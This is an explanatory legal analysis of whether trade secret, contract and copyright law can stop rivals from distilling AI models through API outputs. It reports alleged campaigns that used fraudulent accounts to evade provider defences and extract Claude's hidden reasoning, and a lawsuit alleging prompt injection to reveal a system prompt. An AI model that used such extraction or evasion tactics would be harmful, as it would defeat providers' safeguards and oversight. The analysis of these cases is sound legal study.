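# Can trade secret law stop model distillation from public API outputs?

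## What OpenAI and others say rivals took through the API

Model distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to make small, cheap models that keep much of a large model's ability. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Google, for instance, distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics also distil commercial models for research, and few people object.

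Distillation draws objections when the teacher model belongs to a competitor. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets customers' programs send prompts and receive outputs. A rival can open an account, or use someone else's, and train its own model on the outputs, usually in breach of the provider's terms. In January 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of doing this. DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower reported cost.

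Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Whether it covers text that a developer sends to paying customers depends first on what leaves the developer's servers and what rivals did with it.

### How distillation works

The student's developer first collects prompts, usually focused on the skills it wants the student to learn, such as programming or using software tools. It sends them to the teacher and stores each output with its prompt. It then discards mathematics answers that do not match a known solution, code that fails its tests, refusals and duplicates. Finally, it trains the student on the remaining pairs, adjusting the student's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to make the student more likely to give the teacher's answer to each prompt.

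DeepSeek has described how it distilled its own model, R1. It used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems for which it kept only correct answers. It then trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on these examples. The smaller models improved sharply at mathematics and programming without further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

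Models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the student's training minimises

−Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where q is the probability the student gives to each token in turn. The formula contains nothing from the teacher except its text.

In the classic distillation method, described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. For a language model, this means replacing the single loss term for the chosen token with a sum over the whole vocabulary, −Σᵥ p(v) log q(v), where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "Canberra" 90 per cent and "Sydney" 8 per cent as the next word. From the probabilities, the student also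 learns that Sydney was the most likely mistake, which it could not learn from the word "Canberra" alone. Each example therefore carries more information, but the method requires the full list of probabilities. The model's owner has that list, but an API customer ordinarily gets only the text, or at most the probabilities of a few leading tokens.

A rival can also have the teacher grade answers the student writes, then use the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. The student may never train on a sentence the teacher wrote, so a search for copied text could find nothing. Anthropic has reported that several Chinese developers used Claude this way, which makes it harder to count what they took.

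### What a customer receives

A paying customer receives answers, including code and the commands a model uses to operate other software. The developer keeps the weights, the training data and the details of the training methods, and ordinary answers do not directly disclose any of them. A student model that imitates the answers behaves similarly but has different weights, so it is not a stolen copy of the model.

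Reasoning traces fall somewhere in between. Many current models write a long intermediate text before they answer, and a student model trained on that text can learn the steps as well as the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers extracting these traces one of the most urgent forms of distillation by adversaries. Providers often withhold the traces for this reason. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude's API returns a summary of the reasoning and a coded reference that lets Anthropic's systems find the original later.

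Efforts to hide models' reasoning have not fully succeeded. Anthropic reported that Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu all built systems to extract Claude's full reasoning. One lab sent more than twelve thousand test requests, most of which failed, and then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked. The complaints therefore concern both answers that the company sold to anyone with an account and reasoning that it had taken steps to hide. The hidden reasoning is a much better starting point for a claim to secrecy.

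### OpenAI's accusation and DeepSeek's reply

In its first public statement on the matter, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it declined to give details. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI's partner Microsoft had noticed people it linked to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data through the API, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence". None of them published that evidence.

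In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek. It quoted an unnamed OpenAI executive, who wrote that an internal review had found DeepSeek employees getting around the models' guardrails "to extract reasoning outputs". American industry figures also told the committee that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and foreign banking channels to buy dozens of accounts, according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*. These allegations were more specific than the one in January because they concerned hidden reasoning and false identities, not just heavy use.

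In a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI again raised the subject. It wrote that it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, and that it knew DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. Reuters quoted both passages in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. OpenAI also described "new, obfuscated methods" for evading its defences, in a passage that Taipei Times (2026) carried from Bloomberg, and mentioned unauthorised resellers. The think tank FDD, which supports tougher measures, summarised the memo in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Its summary describes conduct but includes no count of accounts or exchanges and no logs that an outsider could examine.

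DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about the memo, but it had earlier addressed whether its models learned from OpenAI's. In September 2025, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* in *Nature*. The researchers wrote in the supplementary material that V3-Base, the earlier DeepSeek model from which R1 was developed, had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledged that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have indirectly absorbed knowledge from those models. They denied deliberately adding such text in the last phase of V3-Base's training and, in their replies to the journal's referees, denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

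This explanation is plausible, though limited. By 2024 the web was full of text from ChatGPT, and a model could pick up ChatGPT's phrasing, or even call itself ChatGPT, without its maker opening an OpenAI account. The paper also describes another source for R1's reasoning. DeepSeek trained a precursor, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, with no worked examples from a teacher model. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, told *Nature* he could not rule out that R1 had used OpenAI examples, but that other groups' replications suggested DeepSeek's method could work without them.

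However, the paper does not address OpenAI's accusation about accounts. DeepSeek has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot check what the researchers wrote about it. DeepSeek's critics have also overreached. In testimony to the House Select Committee, Mahmood (2026) called R1 the product of a distillation attack and noted that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve it. External data could come from many sources, so that description is not an admission that any of it came through OpenAI's API.

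### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has published far more numbers than OpenAI. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, through about 24,000 accounts it called fraudulent. In June it wrote to two US senators about Alibaba, citing 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). The September report covered seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five.

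| Disclosure | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not stated |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | not stated |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not stated |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
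| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The rows can't be added into a grand total because Alibaba's two periods overlap by more than a month and the February figures have no dates. They still show clear growth. DeepSeek's July traffic averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, a rate that would have passed its entire February total in under five hours.

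The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much training data a company obtained. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and shown those customers Claude's replies. Moonshot saved at least some of these for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected, and Xiaomi used Claude partly to judge answers. Anthropic gave no total for SenseTime, which bought transcripts from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. A company that buys transcripts this way can hold many of Claude's outputs without ever dealing with Anthropic.

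In February, Anthropic relied on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms to identify who was behind the accounts. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is the kind of detail a real investigation would produce, but the underlying records remain private. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it competes with these firms, and it used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

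### The US government's advisory and China's response

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar charges in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That wording falls short of an allegation that Beijing directed the campaigns. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data.

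The advisory is the most official support OpenAI's accusation has received, but its account of DeepSeek has a problem with dates. The agencies listed models they said DeepSeek had distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so the R1 that OpenAI complained about that January cannot have learned from either. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but Sonnet 4.5 came out too late even for the period they gave. This is a reason not to treat the list as a record of how the original R1 was trained, though it does not discredit the whole advisory.

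Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the charges as a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and none of the six companies replied to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", as quoted in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

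In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee, found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the lawmakers drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. Their finding is not a wholly separate confirmation. Some of the evidence may be in the report's classified annex, which a court in an ordinary civil case could not readily use.

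The clearest admission came from Elon Musk, who testified that his AI company, xAI, had partly distilled OpenAI's models. Unlike the statements about DeepSeek, this was made under oath and came from the side that did the distilling. Because xAI is American, the testimony also makes it harder to present distilling a competitor's models as a peculiarly Chinese practice. xAI's Grok is also among the models that the agencies listed as victims. But "partly" could mean anything from a small experiment to a main part of how xAI trained its models.

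The same uncertainty applies to the Chinese models. A provider's records can establish that someone obtained access, how many requests they sent and whether they gave false names. But the provider cannot see whether the rival filtered out an output, trained on it, or would have reached the same ability anyway. The volume of outputs is a poor guide to their effect. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to about 0.01 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens it reports using to train V3-Base. Yet 800,000 well-chosen examples were enough to greatly improve its small distilled models.

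The three agencies inferred from the "sheer scale" of the campaigns that distillation was the core of these companies' development, but scale alone cannot support that conclusion. Anthropic reported from its own research that fewer exchanges than the labs harvested can produce significant gains. This makes a large contribution from distillation credible but does not measure it in any particular Qwen or DeepSeek model. Better evidence would have to come from the student model's developer, through its training data, internal experiments, and comparisons between versions trained with and without the teacher model's outputs. A lawsuit might force the developer to disclose some of this, but the American companies have preferred to lobby. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global that this is because neither American nor Chinese law gives them a clear claim to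 bring (*AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026).

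## Whether trade secret law covers model outputs

In the United States, a company can sue over a stolen secret under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) or under state laws that closely resemble it. The DTSA covers almost any business or technical information, including code, methods and compilations of data. But an AI developer has difficulty showing that what a rival took was secret and that the rival took it wrongfully.

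### The statutory test

The main terms are in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), section 1839 of title 18. To win, the owner must show that:

1. other people who could profit from the information do not generally know it and could not readily ascertain it by proper means;
2. the information has economic value for that reason;
3. the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret; and
4. the defendant misappropriated it.

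A defendant misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Using or disclosing the secret without consent is also misappropriation in some circumstances, such as when the defendant learned it under a duty to keep it secret or limit its use.

Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and electronic espionage. They do not include reverse engineering, independent derivation, or "any other lawful means of acquisition". Reverse engineering means studying a lawfully obtained product to figure out how it works. For example, a manufacturer may buy a competitor's machine, take it apart and use what it learns.

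An AI developer could claim a trade secret in a single output, in a large collection of outputs, or in the hidden model behind them. The hidden model includes the weights, the full reasoning traces and the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to each user's message).

### Why a single output is not secret

A single output fails the first condition because the provider sends it to a customer, and anyone else with an account can ask the same question. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, considers this the main obstacle to a trade secret claim over distillation.

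Ownership of the outputs is a further problem. Jenkins (2026) notes in *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, a post for the intellectual property blog IPKat, that model providers usually transfer ownership of outputs to the user. Only a secret's owner can sue under the DTSA, and a customer who owns an output can ordinarily publish it. A provider might argue that a customer who broke the terms never gained ownership, but it would still have to explain how text that it lets its other customers publish can be secret.

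Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, points out in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* that trade secret law does not require a human creator, and argues that even purely AI-generated material can qualify. A company could therefore protect outputs that it kept in-house, but an API provider sells its outputs. The answer to an unusual prompt may well be unknown to anyone except the customer who received it, but then any secret more naturally belongs to the customer.

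### Compulife and the mass of outputs

The best precedent for protecting a large set of outputs is a case about life insurance quotes. Compulife sold access to an encrypted database of insurers' rates, some of them not publicly available. It also ran a free website where anyone could enter a few personal details and receive quotes calculated from the database. A competitor hired a hacker whose bot requested quotes for every combination of details in one New York zip code and one Florida zip code. In four days the bot collected more than 43 million quotes, which would have taken people thousands of hours. Compulife alleged that the competitor then used the quotes on its own websites.

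The trial judge rejected the trade secret claim over the bot because the public could obtain any of the quotes. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, set that decision aside. Judge Newsom (2020), in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman*, agreed that no individual quote was a secret, but reasoned that taking enough of them must at some point amount to taking the database, because otherwise the law's protection for compilations would mean nothing.

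The court decided only that public access to each quote did not automatically defeat the claim. It left a new trial to determine whether the bot had taken enough and whether its means were improper. Newsom wrote that Compulife had implicitly allowed people to collect as many quotes as they humanly could, so using a bot to collect more "may well be" improper. He compared this to a 1970 case in which photographers flew over a DuPont methanol plant. They argued that they had broken no law and breached no confidence, but the court there still found the photography improper.

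Compulife won the second trial, and the appeals court upheld the trade secret judgment in 2024, including about $184,000 in compensation and $368,000 in punitive damages. Judge Brasher (2024), in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Moses Newman*, acknowledged that nobody knew what share of the database the competitor had taken, and the trial court's estimate ranged from 3 million to 43.5 million quotes. It was enough that the amount taken posed a competitive threat. But Brasher wrote that scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, "may be perfectly legitimate". These defendants had gone further by copying the order of Compulife's copyrighted code, which their bot needed to obtain the quotes.

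One of the defendants asked the Supreme Court to review the case. His lawyers argued that the website had set no limit on requests and required no agreement to any terms, and that the DTSA expressly permits lawful acquisition (Diaz, Colomar Garcia, Hadaway and colleagues, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2024). The Court declined in February 2025, which left the judgment in place without endorsing its reasoning (WilmerHale, *Readily Ascertainable*, 2025). The defendants had not claimed reverse engineering in the 2020 appeal, so Newsom did not consider that defence, which an AI company would probably raise first.

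### Whether Compulife extends to distillation

Sarah Tishler, a commercial litigator, thinks a court could easily apply Compulife to distillation (*Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, 2026). In both cases, a competitor uses a machine to collect far more answers than a person could, then builds a rival product with them. She relies on the 2020 opinion, which left open whether using the bot counted as improper means. The 2024 judgment supports her better on that point, though it also ties the finding to the copied code. Hrdy also expects that courts may treat distillation as improper, especially where the provider's terms forbid it.

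Sokhansanj replies that Compulife involved a proprietary database and copied code, and distillation involves neither. The database matters because Compulife's rates existed before the bot collected any quotes, and every quote came from those rates. A language model has no stored collection of answers for a rival to copy. The rival creates the collection by writing prompts and saving the answers on its own computers. A provider would therefore have to argue that the answers together reveal some other secret, such as how the model works.

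Newsom's comparison between people and bots also fits an API poorly. Compulife built its public website for people looking for insurance, but an AI company builds its API for other companies' programs, so a large number of automated requests cannot by itself show that the customer exceeded its permission. The argument is stronger for a consumer chat service. Jenkins notes, for instance, that Anthropic's consumer terms forbid scraping and automated access.

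### The hidden model

A closed model's weights are much easier to call secret than its outputs, and they would be very valuable to a competitor, but distillation does not copy them.

Tishler describes a theory that tries to get around this by treating the secret as the "aggregate of learned representations" inside the teacher model, which its owner makes available only through controlled access. Newsom's opinion offers some support, because under it a defendant can be liable for taking only part of a secret. He also defined use broadly, as any exploitation of a secret that is likely to injure its owner or enrich the defendant.

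The theory is still difficult for the developer to use. A rival that has learned how the teacher works by studying its answers appears to have reverse engineered it. If the rival has learned only to produce similar answers, it is hard to say which secret it acquired, because skill at algebra or programming is not a secret and competing models have it too.

The system prompt is easier to identify, and it was the subject of the first prominent lawsuit of this kind. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued the Canadian company Pathway Medical in Massachusetts on 26 February 2025. *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Louis Mullie, Pathway's chief medical officer, used a Florida medical professional's identification number to register. It also alleges that he tried to trick the model into revealing its system prompt, for example by asking about a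 drug's side effects and adding a request for the model's instructions. This technique is known as prompt injection.

OpenEvidence had good reason to claim trade secret protection broadly, yet it called its system prompt one of its "crown jewels" and did not make the same claim for its outputs. It accepted that competitors may properly test a model's ordinary outputs, much as a soda maker might buy and taste a rival's drink. It did not concede that competitors may train their own models on those outputs, as they would in distillation.

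Pathway Medical answered in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that OpenEvidence never alleged that anyone obtained the prompt. The main incident was a single 15-minute chat in which, according to Pathway, the model kept replying that the questions were outside its scope. Pathway also pointed out that Anthropic publishes its system prompts, which makes it harder to assume that every system prompt is valuable because it is secret.

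The court never ruled on these arguments. Doximity, another company that OpenEvidence was suing, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025. It kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in its case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

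Even a hidden prompt can lose trade secret protection if it is too easy to extract. Hrdy writes that information anyone can get through simple prompting was arguably not reasonably protected (*Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy*, Written Description, 2025). She adds that courts give considerable weight to passwords, other technical barriers and contractual restrictions.

Full reasoning traces are probably the strongest candidate for trade secret protection, since providers deliberately withhold them. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the legal position would be different if distillers could obtain full non-public reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic has since reported that four Chinese labs built systems to extract Claude's full reasoning. If the report is right, his main reason for doubting a trade secret claim does not apply to those traces.

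Anthropic would still have to prove that the labs obtained the real traces, because a model asked to reveal its reasoning may write a new explanation instead. Even a successful claim would cover only the traces, not the millions of ordinary answers that the same accounts received.

### False names and broken terms

The DTSA lists misrepresentation as an improper means, so opening accounts under false names would hurt a rival's defence. David Rutstein, one of the defendants in Compulife's case, did something similar before the bot attack. He led Compulife to believe that he worked for licensed customers and received code that connected his websites to the database. Newsom thought this could plausibly be misrepresentation.

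But that deception gave Rutstein's websites access to the secret database. A rival who opens an AI account under a false name usually gets the same answers as an honest customer. Lying may make the rival's conduct improper, but those answers still aren't secret. The lie matters much more if the rival also extracts hidden reasoning. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, Hrdy likewise saw both the borrowed medical credentials and the prompt injection as possible improper means of reaching a hidden prompt.

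AI providers also commonly forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. Even if that ban is an enforceable contract term, it does not easily create the duty that trade secret law requires. Breaching a duty counts as improper means only if the duty was to maintain secrecy, and a customer who is allowed to publish an answer has no such duty. The DTSA's separate rule on use covers a duty to "limit the use" of information, which sounds closer to a ban on training, but it applies only if the information is already a trade secret. Hrdy also doubts that courts would read a duty of confidentiality into standard terms that millions of users accept without negotiation.

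Courts disagree about whether breaking such terms turns reverse engineering into an improper means. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that it does not (cited by the lawyers Jennifer Kenedy and Jorden Rutledge in Law Bulletin Media, 2025). Hrdy notes that other courts have treated knowingly violating a website's terms as improper by definition.

Her own view is more favourable to distillers than her prediction about the courts. According to Rutgers Law's summary of another of her articles, she argues that the DTSA protects reverse engineering of publicly distributed AI models whatever the standard terms say, so state law cannot treat it as misappropriation. This argument would help a company that openly bought access and studied the answers, but it would be less helpful to one that lied about who it was, because the DTSA itself treats misrepresentation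 as improper.

European law gives contracts more weight than US law does. According to Jenkins, Recital 16 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive allows reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product unless a contract restricts it. A clear ban on reverse engineering in a provider's terms could therefore remove a defence that a rival might keep in the United States. The provider would still need a trade secret, and Jenkins finds it hard to see how outputs available to thousands of users could be one under EU or UK law.

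### Proving acquisition and use

Even a developer with a trade secret must connect it to the defendant. xAI failed to do this when it sued OpenAI, alleging that two former xAI employees had taken source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted offers from OpenAI. The case did not concern API outputs or distillation.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 because it described what the employees had done but did not allege that OpenAI had received the material or put it into its systems, as Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. xAI amended the complaint, and on 15 June Lin dismissed the case without allowing another amendment. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade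 Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

An API provider would start with better evidence than xAI had, because its own records show which accounts received which outputs. It would still have to link those accounts to the rival and show that the rival obtained something secret. If it sued over use as well as acquisition, it would also need evidence of what the rival did with the material.

Tishler calls this last difficulty the black box problem, because even a model's developers usually cannot trace an ability to specific training material. Courts do accept indirect evidence. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company persuaded a court that a rival could not have developed its technology independently in the ten weeks after a key employee left. In another case, a claim survived because the software had the same unusual bugs as the original.

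Both kinds of evidence are less reliable for language models. Rivals often improve quickly without stealing anything, and a model can pick up another's quirks from the open web. A defendant could also argue that it used the provider's model only to check its own. This might not be a complete defence, because checking a model with someone else's secret could still count as use. But the provider would then have to prove more than that the rival had collected the outputs.

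### Developers who use a distilled model

A company can be liable without using the teacher model's API itself. The DTSA covers anyone who uses a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came through a person who acquired it by improper means. Compulife's competitors said they had innocently bought their data from a third party, but Judge Newsom was unconvinced because they had hired the hacker and watched her work.

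An AI company that buys stolen reasoning traces from a data vendor could face a similar claim if the circumstances should have made it suspicious. Tishler raises the harder case of a start-up that builds a product on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's developer had distilled it from a competitor's model. The start-up downloaded the weights and may never have seen the traces.

Public accusations, such as the US agencies' advisory naming six Chinese companies, make it harder for such a start-up to claim complete ignorance. But a start-up can know that a model was distilled without having reason to know that it contains a trade secret. Most of the outputs may never have been secret. The provider would also have to show that a secret survived in weights anyone could download.

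### Ten million prompts under the test

Suppose a company sends 10 million prompts to a competitor's API in 30 days and trains a rival model on the answers. It could use one account in its own name, or it could open 5,000 accounts under false names and send about 67 prompts a day from each, so that every account looks like an ordinary customer. Both approaches break the provider's ban on training competing models.

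| Claimed secret | One honest account | 5,000 false accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A single output | Fails, because the provider gave it to a customer who could publish it | Fails, because a false name does not make the output secret |
| All 10 million outputs | Probably fails, because the provider sold automated access and the customer assembled the collection | Still weak on secrecy, but the deception strengthens the argument from Compulife |
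| The weights | Secret, but the rival did not obtain them | Secret, but the rival did not obtain them |
| The system prompt or full reasoning traces, if the rival extracted them | Possible, if the court sees the extraction as espionage and not reverse engineering | The best claim, because the rival used deception to obtain information that the provider had hidden |

The honest company can also argue that the provider did not take reasonable measures to protect its secret. The company sent more than 330,000 prompts a day under its own name. If the provider noticed and kept billing it, the provider would struggle to claim that it was guarding a secret contained in the answers. The rival could not make this argument because it used false accounts, though the provider would still have to identify who was behind them.

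In May 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision directly about distillation. Under the statute, it is fairly clear that using a false name to get a public answer does not make the answer a secret, and that reverse engineering is not improper in itself. It is much less clear whether tricking a model into revealing its hidden reasoning counts as reverse engineering. The Compulife decision does not resolve this, and it binds federal courts only in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where a federal judge could follow or reject it.

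## Contract, computer fraud and copyright claims

Contract law, unlike trade secret law, does not require the information to be secret. A customer can promise not to train a competing model on a provider's outputs even if anyone else may read them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all obtain some form of this promise from their API customers, so breach of contract is the most obvious claim against a rival that distils their models.

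### The bans on competing models

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with OpenAI's products. Customers may still train models that sort or classify data, as long as they keep those models in-house, and may customise OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning service. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

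Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models, or to help anyone else do so. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which is part of the contract, also bars customers from training any AI model on outputs without permission, whether or not the model competes with Anthropic's. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers to develop competing models or to replicate any component of the service. The March 2026 version keeps both bans, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*.

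OpenAI's ban restricts what customers do with the outputs they receive, while Anthropic and Google restrict what customers use the service for. Under Anthropic's wording, a rival breaks the contract by collecting outputs for a competing model, even if it never trains on them.

OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in outputs to the customer. Anthropic's terms also classify outputs as the customer's confidential information, which would complicate any later claim by Anthropic that those outputs are its own trade secret.

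### Acceptance, breach and loss

A provider that wants damages must show that the rival accepted its terms, broke them and caused a loss. Acceptance should be the easiest of these to prove. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains that most US courts enforce online terms if the website gave reasonable notice of them. Meta lost a contract claim against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, because Bright Data had gathered public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. A distiller who uses an API can't make that argument, because the API works only with an account. Signing up under a false name doesn't undo the acceptance, but the provider must show that whoever clicked "I agree" was acting for the rival.

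Proving the breach is harder for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI would have to show that the rival used outputs to develop a competing model, and most of the evidence for that is on the rival's computers. OpenAI's agreement also forbids customers from trading API keys (the codes that identify an account) or getting around usage limits, and it could prove those breaches from its own records. Anthropic likewise forbids customers from coordinating several accounts to avoid detection, or returning through another account after a ban.

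Anthropic's bigger problem is that its terms restrict the damages it can recover. They exclude lost profits and limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which protects a distiller as well as Anthropic. If a rival paid $500,000 for outputs and built a model that cost Anthropic $100 million in sales, Anthropic could recover at most $500,000 under the contract. California law, which governs the contract outside Europe, generally doesn't let a party limit its liability for its own fraud, so Anthropic might get past the limit if the rival lied when it registered.

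OpenAI's May 2025 agreement protects it better, because OpenAI can claim lost profits from a customer who breaks the usage restrictions, and the agreement's limit on total damages does not apply to wilful misconduct.

Both companies' contracts send most claims to arbitration, usually in San Francisco, but let either side ask a court for an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something). An order to withdraw the student model would be far more valuable than an order to stop using the API, since the provider can close the accounts itself. But OpenAI's exception for injunctions covers "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services", and a finished student model no longer uses them. OpenAI might therefore have to ask an arbitrator for that order, and then enforce it against a company in China.

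### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

Henderson and Lemley doubt that the bans would survive a serious challenge. When they wrote in December 2024, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. Their main objection is preemption. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to the same right, and contract claims arise under state law. They argue that if copyright doesn't protect an output, a provider shouldn't be able to use standard terms to create a private copyright in it.

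Federal copyright law can preempt a state-law claim in two ways. Express preemption comes from section 301 of the Copyright Act, which overrides state-law rights equivalent to a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies. To decide whether a right is equivalent, courts usually ask whether the state claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from copyright infringement. Conflict preemption applies when enforcing the state claim would obstruct the purposes of federal copyright law.

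The best precedent for providers is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold telephone listings on disc under a licence that limited the cheap consumer version to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought that version and sold access to the listings online. Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, but enforced the licence because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who make it. A customer who distils a model similarly buys access to unprotected material, agrees to limits on its use and then competes with the seller.

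The Second Circuit took a different approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, which runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching the site's terms by showing its transcriptions in search results. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics. The court held that copyright law preempted the contract claim because the claim was really an attempt to control copying. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

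The Genius dispute is less like distillation than Henderson and Lemley suggest when they call it "almost exactly the same scenario as knowledge distillation". Google displayed the transcriptions to its own users, whereas a student model learns from outputs and doesn't normally reproduce them. The Second Circuit also decided the case by summary order, which is not binding precedent.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), X, formerly Twitter, sued a company that had collected public posts from its platform and sold the data. William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that X's claims over the copying and sale conflicted with copyright law and were therefore preempted, a doctrine called conflict preemption. X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts but was trying to exclude everyone else from using them. Its terms would also have overridden fair use, which permits some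 copying without the owner's consent, and restricted material that copyright leaves free, such as usernames and likes.

Henderson and Lemley find all of these problems in the bans on competing models. But Alsup distinguished X's mass-market terms from a negotiated contract between two sophisticated parties. An API contract falls in between, because both parties are usually businesses but the provider writes the terms. X was also trying to control posts that anyone could see, while an AI provider generates each output for a particular customer. Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other courts, because it is a trial court decision.

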